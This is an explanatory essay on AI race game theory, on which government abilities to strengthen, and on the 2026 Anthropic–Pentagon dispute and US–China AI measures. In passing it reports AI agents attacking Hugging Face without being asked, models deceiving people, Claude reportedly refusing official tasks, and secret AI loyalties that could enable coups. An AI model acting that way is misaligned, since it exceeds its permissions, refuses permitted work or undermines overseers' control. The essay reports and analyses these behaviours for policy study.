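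If two teams know nothing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s*·*e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the safety level becomes *x*/(1 + *e*), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. Both formulas are capped at 1.

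Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams.

| μ | Enmity *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that it was also fairly realistic, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build AI. Ignorance describes the present race less well, because laboratories now compare their models on shared tests.

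Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own can make a race safer or more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means both teams must be weak. The danger comes from close races when teams know both capabilities. As capability becomes more important, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer when capability matters less and enmity is low, as in the second row.

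These results are compatible with Good's theorem, as the first row shows. If neither team knows anything, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. Suppose one team secretly learns both capabilities while the other carries on as before. The informed team can then take as many precautions as possible while still winning, which doubles its expected payoff to 0.5 and lowers the probability of disaster to about 0.44. But if both teams learn both capabilities, and each knows that the other has, they push each other to take fewer precautions. Each then expects a payoff of only 0.17, less than if neither had learned anything.

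### Enmity and the gap between teams

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every column of the table, while giving the teams more information often increases it. Because enmity is part of a team's goals and knowledge of capabilities is part of its decision quality, changing goals reduces danger more reliably in this model than improving decision quality does.

The goal that matters here is low enmity between teams, which is narrower than value alignment. Two teams could both care deeply about humanity and still have high enmity because each believes the other would use AI badly. Selecting teams for good intentions would not prevent a race between them. Two selfish companies that owned large shares in each other might race less, since each would profit from the other's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing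 on common aims.

Enmity also depends partly on beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a large military advantage. If a state exaggerates what its rival would do after winning, an accurate account of the rival's intentions could lower *e*. That would be a gain from better reasoning, but about intentions rather than capabilities.

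Reforms that speed up one team also change the gap between the teams. Suppose better management helps the follower build AI faster, so that the gap *d* shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. With enmity at 0.5 and both capabilities known, the probability of disaster rises from 0.4 to 0.8, even if the follower means well. Helping both teams equally changes neither the gap nor the risk, and helping only the leader reduces the risk.

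That last result may not hold in other models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford in which a wider gap between leader and follower raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. Strengthening the leader is therefore a doubtful way to make a bitter rivalry safer.

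Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With μ and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0.5 to 0.8 if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and from 0.67 to 0.83 if they know everyone's. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team will win by taking large risks.

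### When the best team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck by giving each state a chance of winning that rises with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 6, and about 88 per cent when it is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. For the values of μ and *e* that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (1.44 and 0.9), making both states' capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, since a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks. At every level of decisiveness, a race in which states don't know their own capabilities is at least as safe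 as one in which each state privately knows its own.

The 2013 warning about public information is therefore correct for close, hostile and predictable races, but not for all races. A race may also become more predictable as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily, kept its work secret and later carried out the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Better knowledge of the technology seems to have made the race more dangerous, regardless of what each side knew about the other.

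Emery-Xu and colleagues give other historical examples that point in different directions. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one.

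Public information had the opposite effect in the space race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and built six weapons without provoking a race. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and each has other plausible explanations. Rushing to build missiles or satellites also differs from cutting precautions against a disaster that would affect everyone.

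States are unlikely to have fully public information about AI in any case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. Assessments are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. If each believes it is just behind, both may cut precautions to catch up.

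### When rivals can watch and respond

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single choice that all the teams make at once. A team cannot slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and then decide whether to continue. When teams can do this, they can also use information to check whether their rivals are showing restraint.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research. A firm may be willing to pace as long as its rival does, and to race if it catches the rival racing.

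This threat works only if each firm finds out soon enough that the other is racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases its models, and calculate whether a firm gains by racing, given how long its rival takes to notice. With one set of invented values in their formula, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, so neither firm would try it. If the rival takes half a unit of time to notice, racing is worth 0.42, because the firm that races builds a lead and keeps it. In this example, firms would stop pacing if the delay were longer than about 0.27 units.

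Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal progress before release, for example by admitting outside evaluators. Transparency is less useful if the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits, because the firms race whatever they can see, or if the risk is high enough that pacing can last however long the delay. Between these extremes, both firms may still race, since a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

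Faster detection can occasionally do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each firm is too slow to detect that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. If detection is fairly fast but each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. This temptation can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

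These results are consistent with the 2013 model because they concern a different kind of knowledge. A firm has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind, but a reason to slow down if it learns that its rival has done so. In practice, an evaluator who confirms that a laboratory has kept its promise might also reveal how close it is to the leader, unless the two sides agree on what the evaluator may report.

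Rivals may also be able to avoid a race through agreements that need no outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The follower keeps the deal because it would lose those benefits by breaking it. Such deals do not always work when the rewards of being first are high.

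### Whether the teams understand the danger

Every team in the 2013 model knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting precautions. If real teams underestimate the risk, better information could make them safer. Suppose again that *d* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, but the follower thinks every risk of disaster is only four-fifths of its true size. The follower will now overtake a leader who takes even moderate care, so the leader has to cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.35. This raises the probability of disaster from 0.4 to 0.65, and correcting the follower's mistake would bring it back to 0.4.

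People may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, drops this limit. It models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If they fear it less, both may want a pause but be unable to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races.

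If the same change is made in the earlier derivation, so that the follower values a disaster at −*C* instead of 0, the leader's safety level becomes *d*(1 + *C*)/*e*, again capped at 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity at 1, raising *C* from 0 to 1 reduces the probability of disaster from 0.7 to 0.4. Only the follower's view of disaster enters this formula. Persuading the leader alone is therefore not enough, because the leader would still have to cut precautions to stay ahead.

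Roussel and colleagues also find that confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, much as confidence in the atomic bomb did. A research programme that explained both how to build such a system and why it might escape control could therefore give states reasons both to race and to hold back. The net effect would depend on which finding their leaders believed.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, and cite opinion polls and open letters from researchers. In a 2023 poll, for instance, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But the states in their model act on their leaders' beliefs, and neither the polls nor the letters show how the leaders of rival states weigh that risk against the risk of losing the race.

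## Which abilities to strengthen in states racing to build advanced AI

Leaders of rival states rely on the advice, forecasts and software available to their governments when they decide how hard to race. A reformer who wants to make the race less dangerous can choose which states to help and which of their abilities to strengthen. Writers on AI policy disagree about both choices, and four positions have serious support.

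### Strengthen the better-governed side

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an ambitious targeted improvement in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of computer chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would have less reason to hold out.

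By September 2026, Amodei no longer wanted democracies to develop AI as fast as they could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has started to help build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

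Amodei still wants the democracies to stay ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In 2024 he saw the lead as a source of military and diplomatic strength. The main change in his 2026 position is that he thinks the lead also allows the democracies to slow down.

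Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a large lead gives the leading country time to work on safety without being overtaken. If American laboratories were 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend an extra 12 months on safety and still be six months ahead. If they were only six months ahead, China would overtake them halfway through that work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, adds that a longer American lead would give the United States more influence in negotiations. It also matters which country leads, because voters can remove a democratic government that misuses its power.

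But a rival may respond to being left behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China spent more on AI and halved the 18-month lead, the American laboratories would no longer have time for their year of safety work. China might also act before the gap became permanent, as the declining power does in Fearon's account of war. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and keep China out of global AI governance.

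Forethought suggests offering the rival a share of the gains from advanced AI. These gains could be so large that most of them would satisfy almost any national ambition, so a country that expects an 80 per cent chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent. The rival would get a guaranteed 20 per cent instead of a one-in-five chance of everything. The bargain works only if the rival believes that the winner will still share after it has won, when nobody could force it to.

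The better-governed side may also become worse governed. Forethought warns that even democracies could turn autocratic once they no longer need people's labour, a danger Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. It therefore prefers that several democracies share the lead rather than one holding it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they could increase their bargaining power by building more data centres and advanced chip factories.

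### Strengthen every side's understanding of shared dangers

An AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm the country that built it as well as that country's rivals. Reformers in the United States and China therefore have a reason to want officials in both countries to understand this danger. The race model supports this, because the leader can take more precautions when the follower is more afraid of a disaster.

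Forethought thinks the leaders of both countries would probably want to slow down if they expected AI to advance extremely fast. An economy that doubled in size every six months would be very unstable, and those now in power would risk losing their positions. On this view, leaders only need to understand the risk to themselves, not become more altruistic.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes one or two extra years of such work could greatly reduce the risk of serious harm. If laboratories in one country found a reliable way to detect deception, they could share it with their rivals and lose little by doing so.

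But information about a danger can also make a model more attractive. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei cites Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide, as evidence that governments should make testing compulsory. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software vulnerabilities. Michael saw the model as something his government needed to manage and perhaps use, while Amodei saw its abilities as a reason for restraint.

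Leaders may also understand a danger but fear losing the race more. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his call for a slower pace. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. More evidence about accidents does not address that fear, so a leader who holds it would also need some assurance that the other side was slowing down.

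### Strengthen governments so that they can regulate

Lizka Vaintrob, who warned in 2021 against improving institutions without considering their goals, has since argued for making the US federal government, one of the world's most powerful institutions, more capable. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Vaintrob argues that the government is adopting AI too slowly. Private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the government's AI contracts, and civilian agencies lagged especially far behind.

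A regulator that cannot test a model has to trust the company that made it. Vaintrob fears that AI companies will act faster than officials can follow and use their wealth and position as suppliers to avoid oversight. She also expects government adoption of AI to be more dangerous if it is delayed. Starting now lets an agency hire experts, try AI on minor tasks and learn from its mistakes. An agency that waits until a crisis may install powerful systems without testing them.

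Her two essays are compatible if the US government's goals are good enough, a judgement she does not defend at length. She focuses mostly on civilian bodies and those that govern new technologies, so her proposal is partly targeted. In case the government stays weak, she also suggests that people outside it prepare teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to *The AI Adoption Gap* that agencies would still have to approve, buy and learn to use anything outsiders had prepared, which might take as long as developing it themselves.

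The same staff and software could also help a government race to build advanced AI. An expert hired to test models for a regulator can later move to a weapons programme. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, recommends hiring AI experts and adopting AI faster in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, much as Vaintrob does, but its aims include making agencies more "agile, lethal" and equipping them for the AI race.

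Vaintrob recognises this problem, noting that other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and that government demand would attract more investment to AI. She therefore wants reformers to judge each measure separately instead of speeding up or slowing down adoption in general. Even so, a reader on the EA Forum thought *The AI Adoption Gap* needed a fuller discussion of the risks, beginning with governments' growing dependence on AI systems.

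Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal agencies had adopted AI faster in recent years, but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of its use. A government in this position may become much better at using AI but not much better at regulating it.

### Withhold abilities that could help a faction seize power

People who plan a coup need others to obey them. If a hypothetical plot requires 20 officers and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot has only about a 12 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI systems could do most of the officers' work and the plot needed only three people, that chance would rise to about 73 per cent. Replacing officials with AI systems could therefore remove an old protection against dictatorship.

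Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Forethought summarises. They fear that leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to an institution such as the army or the courts. A developer or official could also give a system a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, so that it served the state until the person it was loyal to needed it. A small group could also keep exclusive access to the best systems for planning, cyberattacks or weapons development.

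Forethought describes several countermeasures. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and could limit what even their senior executives can do with the models. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, have several branches of government oversee it, and publish enough for outsiders to notice a problem.

Reformers can take this position without deciding which governments have good goals. Democracies and autocracies can both lose control to a faction, and an honest government loses little if it cannot use an army of machines to carry out illegal orders. The precautions also address the inheritance problem illustrated by Heldring's study of Prussian officials, because a future government with worse goals would inherit fewer dangerous tools.

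A state that goes without an ability may lose to a rival that keeps it. A fully automated air defence, for example, might respond faster than one that waits for approval from several officials. Withholding an ability from a government also doesn't eliminate that ability. If an AI company refuses to supply its best planning system to the state, the company's executives still have it, and voters can't remove them. Dividing control of a dangerous system among several bodies is therefore usually safer than leaving it with whoever built it.

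### Comparing the abilities

According to all four positions, some abilities are safer to strengthen than others. The table compares seven abilities. Nobody has measured the effects of strengthening them, so the ratings are judgements based on the arguments and models above.

| Ability | Speed of the race | Safety | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Usually slower | Better | Little change |
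| Incident reporting | Little change | Better | Lower, if outsiders see the reports |
| Verification of agreements | Slower | Better | Slightly lower |
| Crisis communication | Little change | Better | Little change |
| Forecasting of rivals | Faster in a close race | Uncertain | Slightly higher, if secret |
| Procurement of AI | Faster | Mixed | Depends on the number of suppliers |
| Automated military planning | Faster | Worse | Higher |

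Risk assessment means finding out what a model could do and how it might fail. It slows a race only if somebody can act on the results. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test models for the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that would accelerate those risks. A government agency could then block a model that failed, whereas assessors alone can only warn people. Assessment may also speed up a race by revealing a valuable ability, as the response to Mythos suggests, but a state that races without any assessment is in greater danger.

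Incident reporting lets one developer learn from another's failure. Anthropic's framework for regulation, published with the June essay, would give the largest developers 15 days to report serious security incidents to a government agency. Reports probably wouldn't affect the speed of the race much, though a very serious one might persuade a government to stop a project. They could reduce the concentration of power if legislators and independent researchers read them, because the incidents might include misuse by officials. This benefit would be lost if only the president's staff could read the reports.

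Verification of agreements slows a race by letting each side see that the other has slowed down. It doesn't have to catch every violation. Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating unnoticed and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *p*. Honesty is the better choice when

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, a detection rate above 25 per cent is enough to deter it. But the loss must be real, and a state that gained a decisive advantage by cheating might not care about punishment. Forethought suggests tracking computing power and AI researchers, but warns that software improvements are hard to regulate and could let a cheater leap ahead quickly. Fist and colleagues want governments to develop better verification technology now, before they need it. Verification would spread power slightly by preventing either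 side from gaining a secret lead.

Crisis communication matters more now that AI agents have attacked targets on their own. Suppose agents from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry, and Chinese officials thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the US government had ordered the attack. Assume that the US government would send a prompt warning after 80 per cent of accidents, but would also falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning would lower the officials' estimate to 36 per cent, while silence would raise it to 84 per cent. A direct line can prevent retaliation for an accident, but it makes a missed call more dangerous. Technical records that Chinese experts could check would make a warning more convincing. Better crisis communication does not speed up AI development, and it has little effect on who holds power at home.

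In the models of races, forecasts about a rival can make a state hurry if the rival is close, but can also calm it if the rival is far behind or less hostile than feared. Secret forecasts slightly increase the power of the few people who read them, because those people can tell the legislature whatever suits them about the rival's progress.

A government with better AI procurement can buy suitable systems quickly and on good terms. Vaintrob recommends standard contracts, faster approval for systems that experts have already checked, and staff who can test products independently. These staff improve safety, but the purchases fund developers and so speed up the race. Depending on one supplier also gives that company great influence over the government. A government with several suppliers and its own experts can refuse a bad contract or notice a hidden flaw.

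Automated military planning has the worst ratings, and it is the ability a reformer has least reason to offer for free. Software that selects targets and proposes operations within seconds puts pressure on rivals to automate too, since a human staff would respond too slowly. Vaintrob warns that automated military processes could escalate a conflict. The software also replaces officers who might refuse an illegal order. It may still have a legitimate use in defence, and a planning tool that only checks whether there is enough fuel is much safer than one that can start an attack.

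### Anthropic's conditions on military use

A supplier can try to strengthen a state while forbidding certain uses of its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two later disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

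In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop the restrictions. In March the department declared the company a supply chain risk, which ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) gives this chronology, citing Al Jazeera and Reuters. Freedom Bunker notes that the government normally applies the label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

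The department had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a separate court. In August a federal judge in California rejected one decision, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after installation. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited instances in which Claude had supposedly refused official tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed these problems.

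On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had read a law about hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full appeals court to refuse on 18 November. Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities. He complained that the company's terms prevented Claude's use for managing battles and developing weapons, a wider set of restrictions than the two at the centre of the failed talks.

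Both sides have a reasonable argument about who should decide. A company's veto over national defence is hard to justify in a democracy, because the government answers to voters and courts, while Anthropic answers to its owners and managers. But "all lawful purposes" leaves much to the government's own interpretation of the law, and surveillance laws may not cover what AI can do. The uses Anthropic refused to support could also help a faction seize power, because they let a few people watch a population or use force without many soldiers.

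The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce conditions on a powerful customer. To enforce them, a supplier needs some continuing influence over its product, and the appeals court treated that influence as a security risk. Conditions may also not take effect immediately. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A government can also look for a more willing supplier and get the same ability despite the first supplier's refusal.

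Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could afford that, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, but a smaller company might have given in. A law banning the two uses would apply to every supplier and would not depend on one company's wealth or resolve. Congress would have to pass it and could later repeal it, but the decision would be public.

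### American and Chinese measures in late 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and prevent unintended hacking. They also promised to have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

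The accord mainly strengthens risk assessment within companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could apply quite different standards and both claim to comply. Vaintrob wanted officials to be better able to check the companies, but the accord does not help them much with this. A foreign government could not rely on it to verify that American developers had slowed down. Shortly before the accord, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether anyone should let the industry police itself, given that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race.

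The federal government has taken some steps to inform itself about AI. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets officials examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Super Intelligence Force he announced on 4 October, which will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. If the deadline runs from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The force's stated purpose includes keeping America ahead in AI, so it could recommend stronger regulators, a faster race, or both.

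Amodei's November essay goes further than the accord. He wants laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace development at the frontier. He says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Rivals could learn more from these evaluators than from an occasional audit, provided the companies let the evaluators report what they find.

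The measures between the US and China focus on communication. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety when they met in Washington in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments would use it to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected a new dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

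These plans would strengthen both sides' incident reporting, crisis communication and risk assessment, which are among the abilities rated best for safety. They do not yet include limits on development or inspections to verify compliance. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more definite agreement, but other coverage does not support this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a general promise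 of more cooperation on AI and no major breakthrough. A day after the meeting, the White House had not published its own account.

Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China objected and threatened countermeasures.

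Washington is therefore trying to widen its lead while helping both sides understand the dangers, a combination close to Amodei's. The two policies can work together if the lead makes American leaders willing to slow down, but they conflict if China concludes that safety talks are meant to keep it behind, or if the United States uses its lead only to go faster. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires in January. If the truce collapsed, officials would have to keep the incident channel working during a wider quarrel, when each side would be quicker to mistake an accident for an attack.
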